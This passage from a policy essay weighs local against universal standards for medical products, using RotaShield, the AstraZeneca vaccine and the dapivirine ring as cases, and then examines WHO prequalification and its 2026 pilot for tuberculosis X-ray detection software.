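In the low-income country, the vaccine averts nearly 100 deaths for each one it causes. Even if it prevented only a quarter of the deaths and obstructed the bowels of 1 infant in 4,670, the highest rate the National Academies considered, it would avert about 1,220 deaths and cause 54.

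RotaShield prevented more deaths than it caused even in the United States. The National Academies committee, which reworked the decision as an exercise, estimated 15 deaths a year with the vaccine on the market, 5.5 of them due to the vaccine, and 30 without it. It concluded that on these numbers alone there was a case for keeping the vaccine. The withdrawal therefore depended on something other than a count of deaths. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk*, a 2012 history based on meeting transcripts and interviews with former officials, partly explains the decision. It found that the CDC was anxious to preserve public confidence in vaccination during several unrelated controversies. That may have been sensible, since parents who lost faith in one vaccine might have refused others. But it was a judgement about American parents, and another country could not treat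 it as a measurement of the vaccine's safety.

### Who refused RotaShield for poor countries

Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, called it "imperialistic" to transfer the American standard to a country where 1 in 200 children die of rotavirus. VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* recounts Weijer's worst case, in which the vaccine would kill 2,000 to 3,000 children a year while the disease was killing 600,000. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, a later article on vaccines for poorer countries, accepted the American withdrawal as prudent but argued that the failure to test and use RotaShield elsewhere "may have cost millions of lives". That figure is probably too high. On Parashar and colleagues' estimate of 361,000 deaths a year in low-income countries, a vaccine that worked half the time would have saved about 1.8 million children in ten years, but only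 if every child had received it from the first day. No vaccination programme starts that fast, though even a fraction of that number would be an enormous loss.

The charge of imperialism does not fit well with how some health ministers responded to RotaShield. At a WHO meeting on rotavirus vaccines for developing countries in February 2000, some ministers were reluctant to use it, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005). An executive at GlaxoSmithKline, which was developing a competing vaccine, thought the ministers lacked evidence. Wyeth had run most of its trials in the United States and Finland, and oral vaccines often work less well in poor countries. Umesh Parashar of the CDC gave VAX Report a similar explanation. Price was another obstacle, since a dose cost $38 in the United States and each child needed three. Some doctors in Delhi later objected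 even to trials of rotavirus vaccine in developing countries, saying that people there would be guinea pigs for a product they could not afford.

The ministers had some reason to hesitate, and they were entitled to. But Wyeth soon stopped making the vaccine in response to its richest market, so other countries could no longer choose to use it. No American official had forbidden Malawi or Bangladesh to do so. According to the 2012 history, American officials foresaw these effects on other countries but did not intend them.

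Replacing RotaShield took a long time because Merck and GlaxoSmithKline each had to test a new vaccine on more than 60,000 infants to show that it did not carry RotaShield's level of risk. The new vaccines reached American and European markets in 2006, but WHO wanted trials in poorer countries before it would recommend them worldwide. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that the vaccines prevented 50% to 64% of severe disease in Africa and Asia, compared with 85% to 95% in the earlier trials. WHO still recommended them for all children in 2009, because a moderately effective vaccine would prevent so many deaths. It judged the vaccines against local conditions, and this time it had local evidence to use.

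The delay did produce safer products. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, an Indian study, puts the risk from the two successors at between one and six extra cases per 100,000 infants in several richer countries, compared with ten or more for RotaShield. *Epidemiology of intussusception among infants in Ethiopia, 2013-2016* cites a study of seven sub-Saharan countries that found no increase with GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine. The harm, like the benefit, may therefore differ between settings, so a calculation that assumes an American rate of harm everywhere, as the table above does, could overstate or understate the harm.

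Researchers also tried to rescue RotaShield, suggesting that it might be safer if infants completed the course before they were two months old. WHO's vaccine safety committee considered the idea in 2005 but found too little evidence for it, according to WHO's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* (2009). The committee added that many countries would find a strict early schedule extremely difficult to enforce. A safeguard that clinics cannot keep to should count for little when weighing risks and benefits, and the same applies to software if its approval depends on checks that nobody will have time to make.

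India later developed cheaper vaccines, and the dispute over the AZT trials briefly resumed. Public Citizen objected that more than 2,000 infants in an Indian trial had received a placebo although two effective vaccines existed. As with AZT, comparison with local care is a weak justification when the sponsor could have supplied something better.

### A COVID-19 vaccine and an HIV ring

RotaShield's balance of benefit and risk changed with geography, but the balance can also change with a patient's age or from month to month. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine could cause rare blood clots combined with a shortage of platelets, and about a fifth of the first reported cases were fatal. In April 2021 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, published tables comparing these clots with the hospital admissions that vaccination would prevent over four months,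 at several levels of infection. At the low level, 55 people in every 100,000 caught the virus each month, and at the high level 886 did.

| Age | Admissions prevented per 100,000 vaccinated, low infection | Admissions prevented, high infection | Clotting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 4 | 64 | 1.9 |
| 50–59 | 19 | 208 | 1.1 |
| 80 and over | 151 | 1,239 | 0.4 |

Among 25-year-olds in a month with few infections, the vaccine prevented about two hospital admissions for each clot it caused, and hardly any deaths. Among 85-year-olds in a month with many infections, it prevented about 3,000 admissions per clot. The EMA kept the vaccine authorised for all adults and left governments to choose whom to offer it to. Denmark, which had few infections and other vaccines to offer, stopped using it that April and then donated more than 350,000 doses to Kenya.

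The local comparison can defend that decision, even though it looks like the export of a product unfit for Danes. A Dane who refused the AstraZeneca vaccine could get another within weeks, but most Kenyans could not. Still, the EMA's tables could not settle the matter for Kenya. The same reasoning applied there, but the tables used European rates of infection and hospital admission, and Kenya's population is far younger than Denmark's.

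Regulators more deliberately reached different conclusions about different populations with the dapivirine ring. This silicone vaginal ring, which a woman changes monthly, slowly releases a drug against HIV. In two large African trials it reduced infections by about 27% and 31%. Daily pills protect much better if people take them, but in earlier African trials many women did not. A woman can also use the ring without her partner's agreement.

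Under a European procedure called Article 58, now known as EU-Medicines for all, the EMA's usual scientific committee works with WHO to assess medicines intended for use outside the Union. It weighs a medicine's benefits and risks for the people who would take it. This differs sharply from the older export practice that MSF's pharmacists criticised. In July 2020 the committee gave the ring a favourable opinion for women in countries with a high burden of HIV who did not or could not use the pills. WHO recommended it in January 2021 as an additional choice. That December its non-profit developer withdrew its US application because the FDA had indicated it was unlikely to approve the ring, given the other options American women had.

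A European opinion of this kind does not authorise sales, so African regulators still had to decide, and Zimbabwe and South Africa were among those that approved the ring. A better alternative has since emerged. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 women who received lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, became infected. Where women can get the injection, the case for a ring that prevents about a third of infections is much weaker than it was in 2020.

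### When there is no expert to oversee the tool

Judging a tool against local care conflicts with the human oversight that much recent AI law and guidance calls for. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, including medical ones, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics says people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. In 2024 two legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa reviewed the reasons for such rules. They found that writers on the subject expect the overseer to correct errors and bias, protect patients' choices, explain results and take responsibility for them. For medical decisions, the scholars concluded, the overseer has to be a medical expert. A clinic that wants software because it has no expert cannot comply, so the rule keeps the tool out of the places that would gain most from it.

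Their alternative rests on the human right to science, which entitles everyone to share in the benefits of scientific progress. They interpret this right as requiring a state to give people access to useful applications of science and to make sure these are safe. They would therefore move oversight from the clinic to the state, which would certify a medical AI tool before anyone used it and regulate it afterwards. They prefer China's approach, which promotes medical AI in rural areas short of doctors, to the EU's, which concentrates on preventing harm. In their view, the right to health includes both safety and access, so they don't propose to trade safety for access.

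Certification can only partly replace a person who catches errors, because the two catch different errors. An assessor with 1,000 known cases can discover that a tool misses 200 of them and refuse to certify it, which a nurse who sees one patient at a time could not do. But if the assessor certifies the tool from the earlier example, which misses 80, the certificate does nothing for those 80 people. A competent reader who looked again at every scan the software had cleared, and recognised half of the missed cases, would reduce the number missed to 40. The nurse also cannot learn from a certificate that today's image is blurred, that the patient is a child and the developer tested the software on adults, or that a man with a low score is coughing blood.

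How much the clinic gives up depends on how good its overseer would have been. The South African review collects evidence that people who check machines get bored, defer to them, or accept advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. A radiologist who has to approve hundreds of readings a day may catch few mistakes. Anyone who insists on comparing the software with the clinic's actual staff should also compare certification with oversight as practised.

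A nurse who can't read an X-ray can also retake a blurred image, check the patient's age, and refer anyone who seems sicker than the score suggests. That deals with all three of the problems above, though she would still miss a faint shadow that only a radiologist would notice. Responsibility for errors is harder to replace. A reader who replied to Vota pointed out that a patient can seek redress when a person makes a diagnostic error, and asked what happens when AI makes one. The reader also asked what the staffing benefit was if a physician had to be present whenever a clinic used AI. The South African scholars would have states provide legal remedies for harm, but certifying a tool does not by itself determine who pays for that harm.

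The proposal also needs a state that can certify tools, and countries short of radiologists are often short of regulators too. Certification does have a large practical advantage, because one competent team can assess a tool for every clinic in a country, whereas oversight needs an expert for each. But that team's mistakes will also reach every clinic.

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, take a middle course and make oversight depend on risk. Their procedure is for clinicians and hospital managers. They begin by asking whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the tool, and reject it if there isn't. Next they look for ways it could fail in practice, such as old equipment or biased data, and check that it meets regulatory requirements. Then they weigh its likely harms and benefits and assign it to one of three categories:

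- Standard use adds no risk beyond what current practice already accepts. The hospital may start at once, with monitoring and little human oversight.
- Innovative use departs moderately from current practice. It needs approval from a research ethics committee, a person who checks the outputs, and a comparative study such as a randomised trial.
- Experimental use departs much further. It needs the same approval and checking, but begins with early studies of safety and usefulness.

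Finally, they consider the cost and, if patients interact with the system directly, their consent. The hospital may still consider the tool if experts disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its risks, but must reject it if they agree that it should not be used.

This procedure works less well in a clinic without a doctor. Allen and colleagues' examples of standard use include software that analyses diagnostic images, with radiologists helping to audit it. In a clinic with no radiologist, software that reads images on its own is a large departure from current practice, so it would probably count as innovative or experimental. It would then need an overseer, which the clinic lacks. The procedure could therefore be strictest where patients have the most to gain.

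Their formula multiplies the probability of an outcome by its magnitude and by the uncertainty of the estimate, for both harms and benefits. Giving more weight to uncertain harms is cautious, but the formula, taken literally, would also reward a developer for having weak evidence of a large benefit. A cautious assessor should discount benefits that nobody has demonstrated.

One of their suggestions would help the clinic. They discuss Consent-GPT, an imagined LLM that prepares patients to consent to surgery, and propose that the surgeon review every patient's consent at first, and later only the difficult ones. A TB programme could similarly send a clinic's first few hundred X-rays to a radiologist elsewhere, and afterwards a random sample of those the software had cleared. This would not require a radiologist in every clinic, and if the programme also confirmed the diagnoses, the sample would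 show whether the software was missing 8% of cases or 20%. Most of the patients whom the software missed would still go undetected.

### Whether local care is a fair comparator

Care in poor clinics is often bad because governments neglected the clinics or companies priced treatments out of reach. Judging a tool against that care seems to reward the neglect. If a ministry let its clinics decline until staff missed 50% of cases, a tool that missed 40% would pass. Supporters of the local comparison can reply that rejecting the tool does nothing to repair the injustice and leaves today's patients with staff who miss 50% of cases. That is a good answer to an outsider who would deny the clinics a useful tool, but it does not excuse the ministry, which should not be able to lower its obligations to the clinics by neglecting them.

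One compromise is to require a minimum accuracy of every tool, however bad local care is. Mainz and colleagues accept that patients may be owed such a minimum, but it can also harm patients. If no tool may miss more than 15% of cases, a clinic whose staff miss half must refuse a tool that misses 20%. Of every 1,000 people with the disease, 300 more then go undiagnosed than if the clinic had used the tool. A minimum standard of honest testing is easier to defend than a minimum accuracy.

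A more practical objection is that the alternative to a tool is rarely doing nothing. Suppose the money for the software could instead train the clinic's staff until they missed only 7% of cases. The software, which misses 8%, would be the worse choice. If training reduced their misses only to 12%, the software would miss 40 fewer cases per 1,000. Trained nurses can also treat patients, which software cannot, but training takes time and some nurses will leave for better jobs. So "the best care they could otherwise get" has to include what the same money would buy. Mainz and colleagues' definition, which uses "reasonably available", does not specify who decides what is reasonable.

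This objection also applied to RotaShield. When Weijer argued that its benefits might outweigh its risks in developing countries, Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata replied in *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine* that cost-effectiveness was then central to the decision. At the American price, three doses for a million infants would have cost $114 million, or about $47,000 for each death averted in the table above. Poor countries would surely have paid less, but at anything near that price a ministry could have saved more children with rehydration salts and clinics to provide them. Indian manufacturers now supply rotavirus vaccines for less than a dollar a dose, which comes to at most about $1,200 per death averted, assuming the same protection.

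Universalists also fear that a lower standard will become permanent. In principle, the local comparison protects against this better than a fixed exception does, because the standard rises with local care. Once the clinic's own staff miss only 6% of cases, software that misses 8% fails the test, just as the case for the ring weakened when a better option arrived. But somebody has to measure the staff again, and the software may distort that measurement. Nurses who rely on it for years may never learn to recognise the disease, so their unaided performance would get worse and the software would look more valuable every year. A programme could guard against that by comparing the software with trained staff in similar clinics that do not use it.

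It is hard to know whether an imperfect first product would discourage better ones. According to MIT Technology Review, GlaxoSmithKline acquired the rights to its own candidate in 1997, even though Wyeth's RotaShield seemed certain to reach the market first. But GlaxoSmithKline hoped to sell to American parents as well as to poor countries. A developer of software for a disease that is rare in rich countries has no customers there to compete for, and it may have little reason to write a second version if ministries are content with the first.

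## The case for an international assessor: WHO prequalification

Whichever standard a country prefers, someone competent has to check whether a product meets it, and many countries that might use TB software have nobody who can do this. Supporters of an international assessor want one expert body to examine each product for all of them. WHO has done this for vaccines since 1987 through its prequalification programme, and in 2026 it opened the programme to an AI product for the first time.

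One advantage of an international assessor is that it would save specialists' time. Few people understand the statistics, software engineering and disease well enough to assess medical AI. If assessing one AI program for TB took four specialists six weeks, 50 countries doing it separately would use 1,200 weeks of specialists' time. One shared assessment would use 24, plus the time each country needed for local checks. The developer would also prepare one file instead of 50, which matters where a country's market is too small to justify the paperwork.

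WHO prequalification also has a political attraction. WHO answers to its member states, most of which are low- or middle-income countries, so no seller or donor country sets the standard alone. A ministry that relies on a seller's brochure or a donor's list leaves the choice to the seller or donor. One that copies the FDA's decisions relies on an agency that decides with American patients in mind, and the FDA's doubts about the dapivirine ring show how badly that can suit women in southern Africa.

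WHO's independence has limits, though. *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated* (Fischer, Lalla-Edward et al., 2025) reports that Unitaid, an agency that funds work on HIV, TB and malaria, supplied more than half of the programme's budget in 2017. The Gates Foundation and the Global Fund added more, and manufacturers pay fees. Donor funding may influence which kinds of product the programme takes on, but it doesn't let donors decide which products pass. HIV products make up 46% of the medicines on the list and 57% of the diagnostic tests, which could reflect the donors' interests, the size of the epidemic, or both.

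### How a product gets onto the list

WHO assesses only products that meet certain conditions. A company could apply with a TB test only after WHO had recommended that class of test, confirmed that the product belonged to the class, and published a technical specification for it (WHO 2022). Similarly, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, TB software must be intended for use in place of a human reader, and WHO's HIV and TB department must already have endorsed the product.

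WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees* describes what happens next:

1. The developer submits a short form, its instructions for use and details of the exact version it wants assessed. Companies new to the programme must also meet WHO staff. WHO then decides whether the product is eligible and which type of assessment it needs.
2. The developer sends a dossier of evidence on safety, quality and performance. If the dossier is incomplete, the developer gets two chances to supply what is missing.
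3. Inspectors visit the site where the company makes the product. A software company has no production line to speak of, so they have to look at how it controls its work, including how it tests new versions and deals with complaints.
4. Reviewers check the labelling and the instructions.
5. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list and publishes a report on the assessment. The company must then report changes and problems, and WHO can remove the product if a later audit finds that it no longer meets the specification.

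WHO has a shorter route for products already approved by a regulator it considers strict. The dossier is smaller, but WHO still inspects the site and reviews the labelling. WHO drew on a review by Singapore's regulator when it prequalified its first TB test, Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra (WHO, 2024).

Developers often make several versions of a product for different regulators, so WHO asks which version a company is submitting. If the strict regulator has not reviewed that version, the company can use the shorter route only if WHO finds no substantial difference between it and the version the regulator did review. This addresses the trick that MSF's pharmacists found in drug factories, which had approval for one production line but exported drugs made on another.

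In 2026 a developer pays $18,700 for a full assessment or $8,800 for an abridged one, plus an annual fee of $4,400 and $3,300 for each application to change the product. All of these fees rise by 10% in 2027. The change fee hardly matters for a condom, which seldom changes, but a software company that made three changes needing assessment in 2027 would owe $15,730 in annual and change fees that year, about three-quarters of the price of a new full assessment. That might lead a start-up in Nairobi to put off an update that fixed a fault, though a large company would barely notice the expense.

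A prequalified product still needs national approval in each country. To help national regulators decide faster, WHO can share its confidential assessment with them if the manufacturer consents, a process it calls collaborative registration. Each regulator remains free to refuse the product, add conditions or ask for local data.

Prequalification is formally voluntary, but a company that wants large orders may have little choice. Fischer and colleagues note that many UN agencies, charities and donors require it for bulk purchases of medicines and diagnostic tests. Products recommended by WHO's HIV and TB department must also complete prequalification within two years, where a route exists, to remain eligible for WHO procurement. If WHO applies that deadline to TB software, any company that wants to sell such software to WHO will need prequalification.

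### From vaccines to generic HIV medicines

Prequalification grew out of UNICEF's purchases of vaccines for children in countries that could not check the vaccines themselves. From 1974, WHO's immunisation programme assessed some of these vaccines for quality, safety and efficacy, and WHO standardised that work in 1987. It added medicines in 2001, diagnostic tests around 2010 and products against disease-carrying insects in 2016. WHO's page for its list of diagnostic tests gives 2010 as the launch of that scheme, while WHO (2021) says it was established in 2008.

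WHO extended prequalification to medicines because of HIV. In 2001 a year's treatment with brand-name drugs cost more than $10,000 in rich countries, and that February the Indian company Cipla offered MSF a three-drug combination for $350 a year. Cipla and other Indian companies later put three drugs into a single pill, which was much easier to take and distribute. Different Western companies owned the drugs and none sold them together, so strict regulators had no equivalent pill to compare with the Indian ones. Many buyers also lacked confidence in India's regulator, as Fischer and colleagues explain. WHO examined the generics itself and began listing HIV medicines in 2002. By the end of 2003 the list included three-in-one pills from Cipla and another Indian company, Ranbaxy.

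PEPFAR, the largest new buyer, would not rely on the list. President George W. Bush had announced the American programme in January 2003, with plans to spend $15 billion on AIDS over five years. Its officials would pay only for medicines approved by the FDA or another regulator they considered equally strict. They argued that WHO was not a regulator and that American money should not buy pills for Africans that no such authority had approved. Their argument is close to the universalist position. MSF and AIDS activists replied that WHO had checked the pills against international standards, and they suspected that the rule served American drug companies. Meanwhile, PEPFAR bought mostly brand-name drugs, so it could treat fewer people for the same money.

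The US government found a way around the problem in May 2004. The FDA would quickly review generic HIV medicines and give "tentative approval" to those that met its standards but could not be sold in the United States because of patents or other exclusive rights. PEPFAR could then buy them for use abroad. Tentative approval already existed in American law, but the fast route to it for medicines meant for patients in other countries was new. The first HIV treatment to receive tentative approval this way, in January 2005, came from Aspen, a South African company.

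Events in 2004 partly supported the American officials. WHO's inspectors found serious faults at contract laboratories that had tested whether certain generics reached the bloodstream in the same way as the originals. WHO took several Cipla and Ranbaxy products off the list, and in November Ranbaxy withdrew the rest of its HIV medicines. But WHO's own inspectors had found the problem, and WHO had acted on it publicly. FDA review was no guarantee either. The agency later gave tentative approval to some Ranbaxy HIV medicines, and in 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA.

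Generics rose from about 15% of the HIV medicine packs PEPFAR bought in 2005 to nearly 90% in 2008, so the American route did work. But it duplicated much of what WHO had done, and the first tentative approval came more than a year after WHO listed the three-in-one pills. An international assessor can save that time only if funders accept its decisions. Funders had no obligation to do so in 2003, and a funder of TB software would have none today.

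### What the programme has achieved

The list now holds more than 1,700 products. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* (Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko, 2025) reports that WHO listed 11 vaccines and 42 diagnostic tests and prequalified 17 medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and cites an estimate that this helped avert more than five million deaths. The estimate comes from WHO's assessment of its own impact. Those lives should not be credited to product assessment alone, because the vaccines saved them, and without WHO's listing some countries would have used the same vaccines based on European or American approval, though probably later.

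HIV self-tests provide a smaller example. Only two countries included them in their national HIV strategies in 2015. WHO recommended self-testing in 2016 and prequalified the first kit in 2017, and the number of countries then passed 40. Five years later it was almost 100, and WHO had prequalified six kits, one of them priced at $1. This growth is evidence of WHO's influence, as Fischer and colleagues argue, but the recommendation and the first prequalification came so close together that nobody can tell how much prequalification added.

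The programme has done less for manufacturers in the countries it serves. Africa has about two-thirds of the world's people with HIV, but Fischer and colleagues trace only five of the 297 prequalified HIV medicines to African manufacturers. None of the 62 HIV tests comes from an African company, although one has a second manufacturing site in South Africa. The high cost of developing medicines and tests explains much of this. Software is cheaper to develop, so African companies should find that market easier to enter, unless the fees and wait for prequalification keep them out. Fischer and colleagues put the fees at up to $31,000 and the wait at up to a year and a half, depending on the type of product. Four of the six authors have ties to organisations that might be affected, including Aviro Health, a digital health company in Cape Town.

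The wait can also be long for established companies. WHO published its specification for molecular TB tests and invited applications in the third quarter of 2022, and it prequalified the first test in December 2024. To speed up the process, WHO (2025) announced a pilot in August 2025 in which one department reviews the evidence for a new class of TB test while another assesses individual products, so that companies no longer have to wait for the evidence review to finish.

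### How tuberculosis software came to be first

WHO's 2021 recommendation of TB software was based on three products. New versions and new brands soon appeared, and countries needed to know whether the recommendation covered them. WHO had no prequalification route for such software. When no such route exists, WHO's TB programme oversees an interim assessment with help from an expert advisory group.

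In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software. FIND, a Geneva non-profit that works on diagnostic tests, ran the products on its own collection of chest X-rays, and the advisory group met in January 2025 to consider the results. WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (June 2025) reported that six products met its performance standard. FIND had analysed screening in the community separately from screening in health facilities, where a larger share of people are ill.

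Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, explain why such a test is worth more than a company's own. Developers may test on tidy collections of images with many obvious cases, where software tends to perform better than it does on ordinary patients. FIND's X-rays come mostly from low- and middle-income countries, and every product is tested on the same ones. For the 2021 recommendation, WHO also required that developers have no access to the evaluation images, since training on them would inflate the software's score, and it hid the brand names from its experts.

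The six products passed a test of accuracy, but nobody had inspected their makers or reviewed their software files for WHO. Prequalification would add both checks. WHO published a specification for it in 2025 and opened a pilot in 2026 that covers TB software, condoms, copper intrauterine devices and male circumcision devices. TB software is the first type of AI product the programme has admitted, but WHO does not appear to have listed any yet.

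WHO was still recruiting reviewers when the pilot began. The *Call for Experts* (2026) sought consultants with at least ten years' experience of medical devices to examine dossiers and proposed changes, at $350 to $500 a day. Expertise in AI was "a strong asset" but not required. The best argument for a shared assessor is that it pools scarce experts, but this depends on WHO being able to hire them at rates that AI companies can easily beat.

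### What WHO asks of the software

WHO's *Screening and triage of TB using computer aided detection software* (2024) is the draft of its final specification, TSS/MDV-01, and shows in detail how WHO approached the task. The draft's title covers both screening, which looks for TB among people who may feel well, and triage, which decides which patients with symptoms need further tests. The final title mentions only screening, but the pilot accepts software for both. The final version still excludes clinical utility, as the draft did, and the pilot still admits only software that replaces a human reader. WHO put the draft out for comment and may have changed some of its numbers.

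Restricting the specification to software that replaces a reader makes sense for a clinic without a radiologist. When software only assists a doctor, the doctor can notice an absurd result. Because that check is missing when software replaces the reader, WHO wanted the software itself to recognise a poor image and warn the user. It also wanted developers to consider heat, dust, altitude and unreliable electricity, and to show that users who are not radiologists can work with the product.

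Developers had to test the software on images that were not used to train it and that came from at least two of WHO's six regions. This is a low bar, because a developer could meet it with data from Europe and the Western Pacific and no African patients. WHO tightened it somewhat by asking for evidence relevant to low- and middle-income countries and for enough patients from different groups, including by age, sex, HIV status and previous TB. It only asked developers to "consider" doing at least one field study with the intended users.

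The draft accepted only fully digital X-rays in the standard medical format, because ordinary picture files can lose detail. This precaution is reasonable, but it excludes photographs of the printed films that many clinics still use. *Bridging the analog divide*, an evaluation of a program called Genki, found that the program was highly accurate on such photographs and reports that it outperformed human readers from the same setting. The photographs were taken under carefully controlled conditions, so a nurse with a phone might not do as well. An assessor applying a strict rule on image formats would not consider that question, even though Genki is among the products WHO has endorsed.

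#### How much worse than a radiologist

WHO wanted to know whether the software was "non-inferior" to human readers, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The draft used margins of 10 and 20 percentage points. If radiologists find 90 of every 100 people with TB, a developer has to show that its software finds more than 80 under the narrower margin, or more than 70 under the wider one. In the clinic with 20 cases, where a radiologist would find 18, those limits work out to 16 and 14 cases.

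Scoring above the limit in one study is not enough, because the result could be due to chance. Suppose the software finds 82% of cases, with a statistical uncertainty of 76% to 88%. It fails under the 10-point margin because its true sensitivity could well be below 80%. A larger study narrows the uncertainty, and the nearer the software's true performance is to the limit, the larger the study has to be.

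According to the draft's calculations, if radiologists find 90% of cases and the software really finds 89%, a study with 257 TB patients has a 90% chance of showing that the software meets the 10-point margin. If the software really finds 85%, the study needs 758 TB patients for the same chance. WHO considered the 85% assumption more realistic because programmes in the field may set the cut-off badly. It recommended at least 760 people with TB and more than 1,500 without it for studies that select patients by whether they have the disease.

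For studies that screen everybody in a population where 2% have TB, however, WHO recommended a little over 15,350 people, which would yield only about 307 cases. That number is based on the optimistic assumption. Under the realistic one, the study would need 41,900 people. A developer whose software found 85% of cases and who followed the recommendation would have little better than an even chance of passing. The mistake would make acceptable software fail, wasting the cost of a very large study, but it would not let bad software through, since the limit stays the same.

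#### Which human reader

The draft was less clear about whom the software has to match. The main text required a panel of at least three trained radiologists, but the annex on sample size called for readers typical of those who would read the X-rays in practice. In many clinics, those readers are very different from trained radiologists, and the choice between the two groups can matter more than the margin.

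Suppose a radiologist would find 18 of the clinic's 20 cases and a general health worker would find 13. With a 10-point margin, software has to find more than 16 cases if it is compared with the radiologist, but only more than 11 if it is compared with the health worker. A program that found 14 would fail the first comparison and pass the second.

Using a panel of radiologists puts WHO closer to the universalists, because WHO measures every product against the care that patients in a good hospital receive. The margin moves WHO some way back toward supporters of the local comparison. But WHO has to choose one comparator for every country, and a country with no readers might reasonably want a product that WHO rejected. The country could legally approve the product anyway, but it might struggle to find a donor to pay for it.

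### Whether a list suits software that changes

Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko think prequalification has worked well for medicines and vaccines but suits AI badly. Mateen and Aryeetey work with PATH, a global health organisation based in Seattle, and Darko heads the African Medicines Agency after leading Ghana's regulator. They object to treating software "like it's a medicine", but agree that a shared assessor could fill a serious gap, since Ghana's is the only regulator in sub-Saharan Africa that systematically reviews medical AI.

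A drug acts on human biology, which varies fairly little from place to place. A model's accuracy depends much more on the patients, the equipment and how staff use it, so an assessor cannot certify it from a single measurement. Mateen and colleagues warn that passing WHO's test could give countries false confidence. How much accuracy varies between sites is an empirical question, but WHO largely accepts that it depends on local conditions. Its guidance already tells each programme to choose its own cut-off with local data. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a study of AI-assisted TB screening, points out that neither the 2021 recommendation nor the 2025 policy statement sets a universal threshold.

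Prequalification could still create false confidence, because a ministry with little money may read "prequalified" as "tested" and skip the local study. But such a ministry would presumably have skipped the study without WHO's list too, and would then have had no independent evidence.

Updates are a harder problem. The FDA now lets a developer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make to its software and how it will test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Mateen and colleagues foresee that a national regulator will allow updates under such a plan while WHO's list still names the old version. The product used in the clinic would then differ greatly from the one on the list, despite having the same name. A regulator might even avoid adopting such plans to keep its approvals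 consistent with WHO's list.

Updates to TB software can change both its accuracy and the cut-off it needs. In a comparison using patients from South Africa and Lesotho, *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* found that version 7 of the program was significantly more accurate than version 6, and that the two needed different cut-offs. A clinic that installed the better version but kept its old cut-off could therefore miss more patients. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, tested successive versions of another program recommended by WHO, and report that nobody had independently compared them before.

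WHO was aware of this, and its draft required developers to record each version and explain why evidence from an old version still applied to the new one. Prequalification also includes a procedure for assessing changes, with reviews that typically take about four weeks. That is quick by the standards of medicines, but whether it is quick enough for software depends on how many changes need review. The draft also recommended that developers consider the FDA's guidance on change plans, but it did not set a rule for listing software whose future changes WHO has agreed in advance. WHO could write such a rule without abandoning the list.

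Mateen and colleagues also object to WHO's statistics. They think WHO borrowed its sample-size calculation from drug research and ignored newer methods for testing prediction models, which are designed to estimate a model's performance precisely. The mixture of assumptions in the draft suggests that the calculation did need more care. A non-inferiority test is still a sensible choice when a programme wants to know whether it can do without a radiologist, because answering that question requires comparing the model with a radiologist.

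### Whether tuberculosis was the right place to start

Mateen and colleagues are surprised that WHO, known for recommending "best buys", would begin with TB software when health budgets are so tight. They consider the software poor value for money, citing a trial and a cost study from Malawi. WHO's specification does not address this objection because it leaves clinical utility to ministries, so a product could meet every requirement and still be a bad purchase.

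They also ask what prequalification adds when strict regulators have already approved several of these products and many countries use them. One answer is that the earlier approvals may cover a different use. WHO assesses whether the software can work without a radiologist, and a European certificate for software that helps a radiologist does not show this. Buyers can also use prequalification to check whether the version on offer is the one that the European assessors saw.

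Starting with TB also had practical advantages. Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom works in WHO's TB department, describe this software as the most mature use of AI in TB diagnosis. WHO had already recommended it, FIND had a suitable collection of X-rays, and a sputum test can show whether the software was right. A chatbot that advises nurses on any illness has none of these advantages. Nguyen and colleagues are also less pessimistic about cost. They cite analyses from India, Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia in which the cost of finding a case varied widely with the number of people screened, the price of tests and the capacity of the health system. If value differs that much between countries, WHO is right not to judge it for all of them, though it could warn buyers more plainly that it hasn't.

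Fischer and colleagues suggest starting with more modest products, digital tools that guide people through an HIV self-test. These tools give advice and direct people to care, and a laboratory test confirms any positive result, so software errors should do less harm. WHO would have learned how to handle software at lower risk, but it would have learned less about judging a model that reads images in place of a doctor, which is the skill regulators lack.

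### Two proposals for reform

Mateen and colleagues would prefer WHO to leave routine assessment to regional bodies such as the African Medicines Agency, because money spent on WHO's reviewers can't be used to build lasting expertise in Africa. Darko leads that agency and has an interest in the outcome, but the argument still needs an answer. Training regulators will take years, and patients are using the software now. A WHO team that included African assessors could do some of the assessment now while building some of that expertise.

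WHO would instead concentrate on generative AI, which few regulators in poorer countries will soon be able to examine. Developers would give WHO a confidential file on a model's design, training data and development. WHO would audit the file, verify the claimed performance and perhaps attack the model to find its weaknesses. There is a precedent in vaccines, where companies already give regulators confidential files on adjuvants, the ingredients that strengthen a vaccine's effect.

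Once WHO had approved the file and at least one country had tested the model successfully on its own patients, WHO would issue a digital certificate. The certificate might be tied to a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anybody alters them. Another country could use the hash to confirm that it had the certified version, then run only a small study to check that the model worked for its own population.

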